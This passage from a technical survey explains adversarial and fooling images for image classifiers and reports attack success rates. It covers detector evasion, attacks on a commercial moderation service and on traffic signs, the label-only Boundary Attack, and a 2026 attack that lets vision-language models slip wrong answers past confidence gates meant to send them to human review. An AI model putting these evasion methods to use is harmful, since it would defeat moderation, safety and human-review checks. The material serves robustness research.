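Distance from the training data doesn't explain the whole pattern. MNIST digits look very different from CIFAR-10 photographs, yet they were the worst base images for attacking the CIFAR-10 network. Sehwag's team suspected that the structure of digit images was responsible. The target class also mattered. When the attack aimed for the class the network considered least likely, the success rate on the CIFAR-10 network fell to 7.1% for noise and to 12.2% or less for every other set.

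Two other defences gave different rankings. Adversarial logit pairing trains a network to give similar class scores to a photograph and its perturbed copy. On an ImageNet network trained this way, nearly every altered photograph was classified as its target class, compared with 48.5% of the noise images. The other defence comes with a mathematical guarantee for small changes to a given image. On an MNIST network with this defence, 0.6% of altered digits succeeded, compared with 72.1% of altered ImageNet photographs and 79.0% of altered noise images. Training had enforced the guarantee only around digits, so these results don't contradict it.

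### Detectors and deployed systems

ODIN divides the class scores by a large number before the softmax and slightly adjusts the input, which helps separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Sehwag and colleagues set its threshold to accept 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. At that threshold, ODIN rejected more than 78% of the unaltered images in every outside dataset, but a PGD attack with a budget of 16/255 made it accept almost all of the outside photographs.

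Noise was by far the weakest base image in this test, although it had been the strongest against adversarial training. The table shows results for a DenseNet, but on a Wide ResNet, another common design, nearly all the altered noise got past ODIN. A single test on noise could therefore have made ODIN look either very strong or useless, depending on the network.

A second detector, which relies on training the classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar images, did better. At a budget of 8/255, it accepted 42–47% of the altered photographs and 20.9% of the altered noise. Even an attack with an unlimited budget did not get close to 100%. The team thought the network's gradients might have given the search too little information, in which case the detector could be weaker than it looks.

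Two tampering detectors were also tested against attacks designed to evade them. Feature squeezing on a CIFAR-10 network stopped none of the altered images, whatever they were made from. On an ImageNet network, 85–96% of the altered photographs got past it, but only 25% of the altered noise images did. The other detector, MagNet, uses a network trained to reconstruct familiar images and flags those it reconstructs badly. On CIFAR-10, more than 90% of the altered photographs and noise images got past it. On MNIST, it blocked nearly everything except altered digits, because the reconstruction error for images that weren't digits was about ten times the detection threshold.

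The team tested a commercial content-moderation service from Clarifai, which sorts images into "safe", "suggestive", "explicit", "gore" and "drugs". They could not see the network's gradients, so they estimated them from the confidence scores it returned. They started with 30 images that the service rated "safe", ten each of handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and Gaussian noise. For each of the four other classes, they altered all 30 images so that the service put them in that class. This took about 3,000 queries on average, and the mean confidence was 0.7. An attacker could use images like these to flood human moderators with harmless pictures.

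A traffic-sign system must handle anything that appears along the road, including logos and custom signs. Sehwag's team altered images of both, optimising them over random changes in lighting, angle and size, and then printed them. The team made only small changes to the logos but could change the custom signs freely within a fixed area. A network that was 98.5% accurate on real signs classified the custom signs as the chosen traffic sign 95.2% of the time. A person would recognise a custom sign as some kind of sign, but not as the one the network reported.

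### Training with a background class

As a remedy, Sehwag and colleagues added a "background" class to the CIFAR-10 network for images that belong to none of its ten original classes. They adversarially trained the network on the CIFAR-10 photographs and 5,000 images from one outside dataset, including perturbed versions of those images.

After training on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the success rate of attacks that started from other ImageNet photographs fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. The rate fell less for attacks that started from VOC12 photographs, from 54.9% to 36.3%. It fell from about 88% to zero for attacks that started from Gaussian noise, even though the training included no noise.

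Other training sets protected less reliably against noise. With VOC12, 24% of noise attacks succeeded at 8/255 and all of them succeeded at 16/255. With MNIST digits, 72.2% succeeded even at 8/255. Training on all four outside datasets stopped the noise attacks at 8/255, but 51.4% succeeded at 16/255.

The method slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, by at most 1% with one outside dataset and 3.1% with all four. It barely changed resistance to perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs. However, it needs examples of outside images in advance, and Sehwag's team acknowledge that resisting every possible kind of outside image remains an unsolved problem.

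### Changing the picture and keeping the label

The attacks so far change the label and leave the picture looking the same. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, did the opposite. They changed the picture until people would see something else, while the classifier kept its original label. If $f_1$ is the classifier under attack and $f_2$ is a better judge, such as a person, the altered image $x'$ has to satisfy

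$$f_1(x') = f_1(x), \qquad f_2(x') \neq f_2(x)$$

A Type I attack changes what an image shows without changing the network's answer, whereas an ordinary perturbed photograph still shows the same thing but gets a different answer. The name comes from statistics, where a Type I error is a false positive. If an attack turns a 3 into a clear 8 and the network still reports a 3, the result is a false positive for "3".

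Small changes to pixels will not turn a 3 into an 8, so Tang's team searched over the short codes of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a picture into a code and rebuild a picture from it. They trained a classifier to identify the digit from its code. To turn a 4 into a 5, the search adjusts the code until this classifier labels it a 5, and penalises any drop in the attacked network's confidence in "4". The penalty starts at zero so that the picture can change, then grows to bring the confidence back. Another network keeps the code close to those of real digits. In one run, the attacked network classified the finished 5 as a 4 with 99.41% confidence, although its error rate on ordinary digits was only 2.73%.

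The team also attacked FaceNet, which measures the distance between two faces and treats a distance below 1.242 as a match. They altered 1,000 celebrity photographs to change each person's apparent gender. Thirty annotators judged whether each result was still a face and whether its gender had changed. Counting only images that also matched the original in FaceNet, the average success rate was 69.8%.

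According to Tang and colleagues, a perturbed photograph fools the network because the network uses a feature that people ignore, while a Type I image fools it because it ignores a feature that people use. They illustrated this with a network that separated points on two spheres, one inside the other, in 100 dimensions. The network used only 90 of the dimensions and still made fewer than one error in 10,000. Changing the other ten could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without affecting the network's answer.

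Defences against perturbed photographs did little against these images. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean digits, feature squeezing flagged 73–90% of perturbed digits, depending on the attack, but only 7.6% of Type I digits. Retraining FaceNet on faces altered by PGD raised its accuracy on such faces to 100%, but the retrained network got only 14% of the Type I faces right. Retraining on Type I faces raised accuracy on them to 55.4%. All the test images came from attacks on the original FaceNet, so none of these results shows how a retrained network would do against a new attack.

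A Type I image and a fooling image are both false positives, but only the Type I image has a correct label. People can see that the digit is an 8, whereas static labelled "3" shows no digit. A Type I attack also needs a correctly classified image to start from. Borji's attack has the same requirement and also moves far from its starting photograph while keeping the model's label, but Borji's images end as coloured noise and Tang's end as recognisable digits or faces. Tang's team dismiss Nguyen's fooling images as based on small variations, but this seems inconsistent with Nguyen's search, which could move any distance from its starting noise.

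The finished image alone may not reveal which attack produced it. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary targeted attack on a genuine 8 could also produce an 8 that the network labels "3". They reply that this requires a second image, whereas a Type I attack transforms the original 3. *Type I Attack for Generative Models*, by Sun, Chen and colleagues from the same group, later extended the idea from classifiers to image generators.

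### From noise to a photograph

Some attackers can see only the label that a system returns, with no confidence scores or gradients. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, designed the Boundary Attack for this situation. It starts with an image that already has a wrong label and moves it towards a correctly classified photograph:

1. Draw images of uniform random noise until the network gives one a label other than the photograph's correct label.
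2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the photograph the same, and check the label.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the photograph and check again. Undo any step that brings back the correct label.
4. Adjust the step sizes so that about half of the sideways steps keep a wrong label. Stop when the steps towards the photograph have shrunk almost to nothing.

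The image starts as static and ends as a photograph with a barely visible change, and the network misclassifies it at every stage. The size of that change is the image's distance from the photograph, not from the starting noise.

For a targeted attack, the search can start from any image that the network already gives the target label. Brendel's team started with a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved it towards a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only the cat, but the network still labelled the image "Dalmatian". The search could also start from one of Nguyen's fooling images for "Dalmatian", though Brendel's team did not try this. The search would then link the fooling image to a perturbed photograph through a chain of small steps, all with the same label.

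The final image lies at the edge of the region with the wrong label, where the wrong class only just beats the right one, so the error may not be confident. If an attacker wants high confidence and can see the scores, the method allows them to replace the label check with a minimum confidence.

The starting noise had little effect on the result. Ten runs against the same photograph ended in two different patterns of change, about equally far from the original. On ResNet-50, the median squared change was less than half that of Carlini and Wagner's attack and about a third larger than that of DeepFool, both leading gradient attacks. The attack used an average of 1.2 million queries per image, although far fewer were enough to make the change nearly invisible. *ADBA* (2024) reduces the number of queries by comparing two directions at the same distance from the photograph. If only one gives a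 wrong label, that direction is better, and the attacker doesn't need to locate the exact boundary along either.

A defence that only hides the gradients doesn't stop the Boundary Attack. Defensive distillation, a training method that hides them, completely blocked the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, but the Boundary Attack still worked, and its median squared change to the image was only about 17% larger than on an ordinary network. Brendel's team also used the attack on two Clarifai services that recognise brands and celebrities, using only the name each service returned. Most of the altered images were nearly indistinguishable from the originals, though some had slightly noticeable noise.

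### Changing the confidence and keeping the answer

Perturbing a photograph can also change a system's confidence without changing its answer. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, tested this on models that answer written questions about pictures. Developers often follow such a model with a gate that accepts high-confidence answers and passes the other questions to a person.

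The team used PGD with a budget of 8/255 to lower the confidence on correct answers and raise it on wrong ones, while requiring the full text of each answer to stay unchanged. They tested four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three sets of questions. For each pairing of model and question set, they used 1,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. They tested seven ways of reading confidence from inside the model, such as the probability of the answer's words or a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The main results don't include confidence that a model states in words.

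They scored each method by AUROC, which here is the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. On the original photographs, the median across the seven methods was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and questions. Under attack, the median was 0.09 or lower in all twelve combinations, so wrong answers nearly always got higher confidence than correct ones.

That attack requires knowing which answers are correct. The team also tried an attacker who assumes that confident answers are correct and unconfident ones are wrong. They could test this fairly on only two of the seven methods, where the AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, which is much less severe but still worse than chance.

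A simulated gate was set to accept 10% of wrong answers on clean images. The attack made it accept up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For one model and question set, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. Each newly accepted wrong answer is a false positive for the gate, even though the model had given the same answer to the original photograph.

Training the confidence classifiers to resist the attack made them less informative. In one case, the most resistant version raised the AUROC under attack from 0.061 to 0.385 but lowered it on clean images from 0.865 to 0.629. Having a separate model check the answer helped only while the attacker had no access to that model. The checker's average AUROC was 0.655 on clean images, 0.571 on images made to attack the first model, and 0.287 when the attacker could use the checker's gradients.

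The attack needs gradients from the model it targets and a separate search for each image. In a minority of cases, the changes are visible on close inspection. Strong JPEG compression shrank the range over which the attacker could move the model's confidence by a quarter to two thirds.

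## Why classifiers are confident about images far from any photograph

An ordinary classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given image $x$. It learns to tell its classes apart, but not to check whether an image belongs to any of them. Training places boundaries between the classes, and these boundaries run through the whole space of possible images, including the parts that contain no photographs. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that their searches succeeded because the region a classifier assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that the class's photographs occupy. An image deep inside the region could then get high confidence without resembling any of those photographs.

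Suppose a program classifies animals as mice or rats by weight alone, and was trained on mice of 20 to 30 grams and rats of 200 to 500 grams. A boundary at 100 grams separates them perfectly. If the program's confidence grows with distance from the boundary, it will label a 5-kilogram cat a rat with more confidence than it labels any real rat.

The variety of the fooling images fits this hypothesis. Separate runs of the pattern search found different images for the same class, so the network's region for that class contained several kinds of unrecognisable picture. However, Nguyen's team did not measure how large the regions were.

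They expected a generative model to be harder to fool. Such a model learns $p(y, x)$, which also gives $p(x)$, the probability of seeing the image. It could label static "lion" and then discount the answer because static is improbable. The team did not test this because generative models could not yet handle ImageNet in 2014. However, *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) cites later studies in which generative models assigned high probability to images from outside their training data. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a generative model that misclassified 0.88% of ordinary digits and 97.5% of perturbed ones. They did not use $p(x)$ to reject any images, so the test shows only that generative training is not enough by itself.

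Oversized class regions explain why a classifier labels static, but not why it does so with high confidence. A ten-class network could assign every possible image to a class and still give each class a probability of about 10% wherever it had no training data.

### The linear account

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are confident in the wrong places because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier computes each class score by multiplying every pixel value by a weight and adding up the results, written $w^\top x$. Adding a change $\eta$ to the image changes the score by $w^\top \eta$. If no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the largest increase comes from moving every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. With $n$ pixel values and an average weight of size $m$, the score rises by

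$$w^\top \eta = \epsilon\, m\, n$$

For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, weights of size 0.01 and a limit of 8/255 on the change to each value, a deliberate change can raise a class's score by 0.96. This multiplies the odds of that class by about 2.6 if the other scores stay the same. Changes of the same size with random signs typically move the score by only 0.017. The deliberate change is about 55 times as effective, and this ratio grows with the size of the image because it is the square root of the number of values.

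The same reasoning applies to images far from the data. A linear score keeps rising as the image moves in the right direction, so the most extreme scores belong to distant images. Goodfellow's team checked this by moving a handwritten 4 in steps along the direction that their one-step attack uses and plotting all ten raw scores of a digit network. The scores followed nearly straight lines with a few bends, and the wrong labels held over long stretches. With larger steps, the digit became unrecognisable and the predictions became more extreme. A perturbed digit can therefore lie on the same line as a fooling image, but closer to the original.

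Goodfellow's team called inputs that a person would put in none of the trained classes "rubbish class" inputs. They ran their Gaussian noise test, with its 50% cut-off for an error, on several classifiers. A maxout network, the main type they tested, is built from units that output the largest of several linear functions. Softmax regression is a purely linear classifier with a softmax on top. A radial basis function (RBF) network gives an image lower scores the farther it is from stored centres.

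| Classifier | Training data | Errors on noise | Average confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with separate sigmoids | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | no errors |

The RBF classifier, the only one without linear behaviour, made no errors, which supports the linear account. Softmax regression was fooled too, so a network doesn't need many layers to be fooled. But softmax regression is the most linear classifier in the table and made fewer errors than the maxout networks, so linearity alone does not explain the difference between them.

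The digit networks were probably reacting in part to impossible brightness levels in the noise. Goodfellow's digit images used values from 0 to 1, but about two-thirds of the values in Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 fall outside that range.

Goodfellow's team concluded that Nguyen's long evolutionary searches were unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet. They thought the fooling images contained patterns because of how the search built its pictures, not because patterns are especially good at causing false positives. The later SPOOF results are consistent with this explanation, since plain static fooled AlexNet as well as patterns did when given enough queries.

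A shared linear component would also help explain why different classifiers make the same mistakes. Goodfellow's team took perturbed digits that fooled a maxout network and tested softmax regression and an RBF network on them. When softmax regression also got a digit wrong, it chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%.

Godfrey (2023), in *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example*, tested the account by letting PGD change an image only within a restricted set of directions. If the attacker controls $k$ of the $n$ dimensions, a simple linear model predicts that success depends on

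$$\epsilon \left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/q}$$

where $q$ depends on how the budget measures distance. For ordinary straight-line distance $q$ is 2, so an attacker with a quarter of the dimensions should do about as well as one with all of them and half the budget. The measured success rates followed this formula.

The linear account is still incomplete. Salvatore and colleagues point out that it does not easily explain why attacks with many small steps beat attacks with one large step. On a truly linear function, the first gradient would already give the best direction.

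### Scaling an image

Hein and colleagues proved part of this reasoning for ReLU networks. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network built from ReLUs, convolutions and the usual pooling layers is piecewise linear. It divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and inside each region every class score is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant.

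Take any input $x$ and multiply all its values by a number $\alpha$. For almost every $x$ there is a class $k$ whose confidence approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows:

$$p_k(\alpha x) \to 1 \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty$$

Here $p_k$ is the softmax probability of class $k$. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical pixel weights within a region. Hein's team expects any normally trained network to meet this condition.

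The proof has three steps:

1. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha x$ travels outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can never re-enter it. There are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one and stay there.
2. Inside that last region, each score is $\alpha\, v_r^\top x + a_r$, where $v_r$ holds the weights for class $r$ and $a_r$ is a constant. Each score therefore changes at a steady rate as $\alpha$ grows.
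3. One class has the highest rate, except for a negligible set of inputs where two classes tie. Its lead over every other class grows without limit, and softmax turns an unlimited lead into a confidence of 1.

With rates of 0.2 for cat, 0.5 for goldfish and 0.1 for truck, and constants of zero, scaling by 10 gives the scores 2, 5 and 1 from the earlier softmax example, where goldfish gets a probability of 94%. Scaling by 20 raises it to 99.7%, and scaling by 40 raises it to 99.999%.

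Dividing the scores by a fixed number before the softmax, as ODIN does, only means the image needs more scaling to reach the same confidence. Hein's team also show that RBF networks, by contrast, give every class nearly the same probability far from the training data, about 10% each with ten classes. But RBF networks generalise poorly, which is why they have not replaced ordinary ones. When Goodfellow's team tried to build deeper versions that resisted perturbed images, the networks could not even fit their training data well.

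The theorem allows $\alpha$ to grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum, so multiplying an image by 1,000 does not produce a valid image. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a confident false positive among valid images. It also doesn't cover transformers, which are not piecewise linear, although the transformer ViT-B/16 was the easiest of Gupta's three networks to fool with static.

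Hein's team tested how much the limit on pixel values matters. They took 10,000 images of uniform noise for each of four networks and searched for the smallest scaling that produced 99.9% confidence. They then clipped the scaled images back to the valid range and counted how many still got more than 95% confidence. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

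| Training data | Median scaling, ordinary network | Above 95% after clipping | Median scaling, trained on noise | Above 95% after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 3,000 trillion | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 9.9 | 0.0% |

Clipping hardly affected the confidence of ordinary networks. Scaling uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it sets about 88% of the values to full brightness, so a typical image in the CIFAR-10 test was mostly white with scattered darker values. This was a valid image, and the network still classified it with almost complete confidence.

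The last two columns come from networks that Hein's team trained to give equal confidence to every class on noise. At each training step they also used PGD to find the most confidently classified image near each noise image, and trained on that too. On CIFAR-10, average confidence on their noise images fell from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest possible value for ten classes. On noise altered by PGD, it fell from 100% to 11.2%. Training on the noise images without the PGD step also lowered confidence on plain noise to 10.0%, but confidence on altered noise was still 98.5%.

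So within the valid pixel range, high confidence on noise is avoidable for a ReLU network, but ordinary training tends to produce it because nothing in the training data discourages it. Outside that range it is inevitable, which is why every network in the table still reached 99.9% with enough scaling.

### The set of confident images

None of this measures how much of image space gets high confidence. Salvatore and colleagues tried to find out by estimating the dimension of the confident region for each class. For an image with $D$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and a class $c$, they defined the network's "perceptual manifold" as

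$$\{\, x \in [0,1]^D \;:\; p(c \mid x) > 0.9 \,\}$$

This is the set of all valid images that the network assigns to class $c$ with more than 90% confidence. They sampled it with the gradient search described earlier, which starts from uniform noise and stops when it reaches the threshold.

Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio. From a collection of images, they computed the covariance matrix, which records how pixel values vary together. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ give the variance along $D$ perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is

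$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_{j} \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_{j} \lambda_j^2}$$

If images vary in three directions, with a variance of 4 in each, the ratio is $12^2/48 = 3$. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, the total is still 12, but the ratio is $12^2/102 \approx 1.4$ because most of the variation lies along one direction.

They made a second estimate from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first about half the time in one dimension, but only about once in a million cases in twenty dimensions. The ratio of the two distances therefore indicates the dimension, although the method underestimates it badly when the dimension is high and there are few samples.

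Salvatore's team first tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 94.78% on clean photographs, but its robust accuracy was 0%, meaning the attacks changed its answer on every photograph it had classified correctly. The participation ratio was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for the network's confident images and about 10 for CIFAR-10 photographs of a single class. The nearest-neighbour estimates were at least 500 for the confident images and about 20 for photographs.

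The team call this gap "exponential misalignment". Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so they infer that networks confidently assign to a class exponentially many images that people would not put there. They also propose that this gap explains why a small perturbation to a photograph can fool a network. If the set of images that a network confidently labels "cat" extends through nearly all of image space, every photograph of a dog must lie close to it.

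### The distance to a confident image

To connect dimension with distance, the team used a simplified model in which the confident set is a solid ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$. Its centre is a random point. They derived an approximate squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid:

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R_{\mathrm{eff}}\right\}^2$$

The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. Each of these directions contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random pixel values. The second term applies when the point also lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the directions where the ellipsoid has width. $R_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

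The team drew the radii uniformly between 6 and 30, which gives $R_{\mathrm{eff}} = \sqrt{372} \approx 19.3$. For a 20-dimensional ellipsoid in the CIFAR-10 space, the first term is $3052/6 \approx 509$, and the second is zero because $\sqrt{20/6} \approx 1.8$ is less than $R_{\mathrm{eff}}$. The squared distance is therefore about 509, close to the 512 between two random images. For a full 3,072-dimensional ellipsoid, the first term is zero and the second is $(22.6 - 19.3)^2 \approx 11$.

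Salvatore's team give roughly 50 for this last case, not 11. The figure of 11 comes from treating the ellipsoid as a sphere of radius 19.3, which ignores its short axes. Dividing each squared offset from the centre by the squared radius in that direction, then adding the results, shows how far outside the surface a point lies. The total is 1 at the surface. For a typical random point it is 1.4 with the sphere and 2.8 with the ellipsoid, so the ellipsoid's surface is further away. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid itself gives about 52, which agrees with the team's figure.

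Either way, distance falls steeply as dimension rises. But even a squared distance of 11 is well above 3.02, the most that an attack with a budget of 8/255 can cover on CIFAR-10. With these radii, the model illustrates the trend but does not predict that attacks within the usual budget succeed.

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) proved a related theorem about data that, like photographs, vary in far fewer directions than there are pixels. For two-layer ReLU networks, this gap does not reduce accuracy on ordinary data but makes the network more vulnerable to changes that lead away from the data. The result does not depend on the dimension of the confident set.

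### More robust networks

If high dimension causes vulnerability, networks that resist attacks should have confident sets of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, none trained with dimension in mind. The most robust networks had participation ratios averaging about 250, still about 25 times the figure for photographs. Dimension also varied widely between classes.

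| Robust accuracy of the network | Participation ratio | Appearance of the images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 | Static |
| 43.21% | From 1,397 for dog to 3,016 for frog | Unrecognisable |
| 60.04% | 307 for dog, 289 for horse | A recognisable dog and horse |
| 71.07% | 140 for horse, 133 for dog, 80 for deer | A recognisable horse, dog and deer |

The last two rows list only the classes that produced recognisable images. For other classes, even these robust networks mostly gave noise-like pictures.

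Other statistics also moved towards those of photographs without reaching them. In photographs, coarse shapes carry much more of the variation than fine detail. The two carried equal amounts in images from the ordinary network, as in white noise, while coarse shapes carried more in images from robust networks. But the main directions of variation in robust networks' images matched those of photographs barely better than chance.

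Confident sets with fewer dimensions were farther from the starting noise. The squared distance was close to zero for the highest-dimensional sets and about 600 for the lowest. These distances are upper limits, because the search may not find the nearest confident image.

The pattern held on ImageNet at a confidence threshold of 80%. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of one class. More robust ImageNet networks had lower ratios and larger distances.

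The study did not test whether directly reducing a network's dimension makes it more robust, so the link is a correlation. Adversarial training could lower dimension and raise robustness separately. The fixed 90% threshold also complicates the comparison. Robust networks usually give only 60–70% confidence to CIFAR-10 photographs that they classify correctly, so the threshold excludes most of these photographs. It excludes few for an ordinary network, whose confidence often exceeds 95%. The study therefore compares a typical part of an ordinary network's region with an unusually confident part of a robust network's region.

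### CLIP and the gibberish caption

CLIP has no fixed classes, so the team defined its confident set as all images that score at least 0.6 with a given caption. At CLIP's full input size of 150,528 values, the set's participation ratio was above 135,000 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", compared with about 20 for real photographs of such scenes. The nearest-neighbour estimates were at least 3,450 for CLIP and about 45 for photographs.

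The confident set for a string of random letters, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", had about the same dimension as the sets for the meaningful captions. In a smaller test with 32-by-32 images, "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a truck" had participation ratios of 2,650 and 2,652.

These results make it hard to interpret the dimension as a property of CLIP's concept of a bedroom, since a caption that expresses no concept gives the same dimension. The threshold of 0.6 also excludes practically all ordinary photographs, which score only about 0.3 with simple captions. The dimension therefore describes how CLIP responds to optimised images, and is weak evidence of how broadly it recognises bedrooms.

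### What the participation ratio measures

The set of images that a network accepts and the set that people accept probably both have full dimension in the ordinary sense, although the comparison between 3,060 and 10 seems to be between these two sets. A network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so if an image gets 95%, every image close enough to it gets more than 90%, whichever of the 3,072 values change. The set of images that get more than 90% therefore contains small solid regions with all 3,072 dimensions, in robust networks as well as ordinary ones.

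The same applies to people, who still see a cat in a photograph after a very faint change to any combination of pixels. The figure of about 10 describes the spread of the photographs in CIFAR-10, not the full set of images in which people would see a cat.

The participation ratio describes how a sample of images spreads out, so it can depend on how the sampling starts. Salvatore's team started every search from uniform noise, which already varies equally in all directions. For $N$ samples of pure noise with $D$ values each, the expected participation ratio is about

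$$\frac{D}{1 + D/N}$$

With the team's one million samples, this gives about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 images, close to the reported figure of about 3,060 for the ordinary network's confident images. On ImageNet, the formula gives about 131,000 for untouched noise, and the reported figure for ResNet-50 is over 130,000. In the ordinary networks, the search barely changed the images before reaching the threshold, so the images kept the statistics of the noise, as expected.

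By the same reasoning, a search that started from photographs and moved them just as little would give a participation ratio close to that of the photographs. At the extreme, a deterministic search that always started from the same grey image would end at the same image every time, so its samples would have no spread, even though the set being measured would be the same in each case.

The starting noise explains only part of the result. Searches on the most robust networks also began from noise, yet the participation ratio fell to about 250, because the search had to move the images a long way and push them towards common shapes to get high confidence. The low ratios therefore reflect real properties of those networks. But the two predictions that the team tested are less independent than they appear. If a confident image is close to almost any noise image, the samples will stay close to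 the noise and have a high participation ratio, so the method alone would produce some correlation between distance and dimension.

A high ratio does not imply a large volume either. A million separate noise images have no volume, yet their ratio is about 3,063. The share of random images that get more than 90% for each class without any search would be a more direct estimate of volume. Goodfellow's noise tests came close to measuring this, and the results were very uneven across classes. On MNIST, 45.3% of the maxout network's false positives were 5s and none were 8s. In Salvatore's results for the ordinary network, every CIFAR-10 class had nearly the maximum dimension. The networks were different, but a near-maximum dimension for every class is compatible with large differences in how often plain noise falls into each one.

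### Starting from photographs instead

Salvatore's team checked whether their distances depended on starting from noise. They repeated the search for the CIFAR-10 class "truck", starting from photographs of other classes. Across the networks, the distances from photographs correlated strongly with those from noise but were consistently slightly lower. The team concluded that noise is a good substitute for photographs when measuring distance.

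This supports using noise to rank networks by how far an image must move to become a confident "truck". The comparison covers only distances, so it doesn't settle the question about dimension. The distance to a confident "truck" also differs from the distance to a mistake, because an attacker who only wants a wrong label can make a smaller change. The network with 71.07% robust accuracy still fails on nearly 29% of test photographs when an attacker has a budget of 8/255, although reaching a chosen class with 90% confidence takes much larger changes.

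An earlier paper, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), used a different measure of dimension. Two of the three people who wrote the 2026 paper also worked on this one. The search started from a CIFAR-10 training photograph outside the target class and could move only within a random flat slice of image space through that photograph. The researchers varied the number of dimensions in the slice.

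The method relies on a rule about when flat objects meet. In a three-dimensional room, a line and a plane generally cross because their dimensions add up to three, while two lines generally miss. If slices with $d$ dimensions are just large enough to reach the target class reliably in a $D$-dimensional image space, the class region has an effective dimension of about $D - d$. For an ordinary ResNet, slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach 50% confidence in every class, so all ten class regions had effective dimensions above 3,000.

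This measure depends on how wide a region looks from the starting point, so a solid region does not always get the full dimension of 3,072. A solid ball whose radius is a tenth of the distance to its centre would have an effective dimension of about 31, a hundredth of the full dimension. Fort and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and averaged over many starting points. They report that choosing starting images from other distributions made no difference.

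Their results are better evidence than the participation ratio that confident regions are easy to reach from photographs. But the search, as they describe it, does not keep pixel values within the valid range, so it could raise the classifier's confidence partly by moving towards the extreme inputs covered by Hein's theorem.

The two studies also found opposite trends. In the 2022 study, networks that were more robust to random noise and common image damage had higher-dimensional regions. Wider networks and larger training sets also raised the dimension. Training on randomly shuffled labels lowered it, even though such a network learns nothing it can apply to new photographs. Averaging several networks lowered it too, while improving accuracy.

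The studies measured different kinds of robustness, to random damage and to deliberate attack, and used different thresholds and definitions of dimension. Their opposite trends therefore do not directly contradict each other, but they are evidence against treating low dimension as a general sign that a network sees images as people do.

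## What people see in the two kinds of image

A fooling image has no correct label only if people see nothing in it. Nguyen's team described some of their images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this claim in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, which reports eight online experiments with about 1,800 people. In most of them, participants learned that a machine had named the object in each picture, and had to guess the machine's answer.

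Four of the experiments used 48 of Nguyen's patterned images, with the labels AlexNet had given them. In the easiest task, people saw a pattern and two labels, one from the network and one taken at random from the other 47 images. They chose the network's label 74% of the time. They chose it 62% of the time when the alternative was the label the network ranked second, such as "pretzel" for a golden blob labelled "bagel". Two further groups chose from all 48 labels, and one of these groups was asked only to say what the picture was.

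People saw eight of Nguyen's static images together. Each time they saw a label, such as "robin" with five photographs of robins, they picked the image that matched it best. They matched each of the eight to its label more often than chance, and they improved with practice. Zhou and Firestone say that looking very closely may reveal a small object in each image, often near the centre.

The other experiments used handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a patch of visible noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with altered textures.

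Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people beat chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often the average person matched the network.

| Images | Choice | People above chance | Average match | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
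| Patterns | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns | 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
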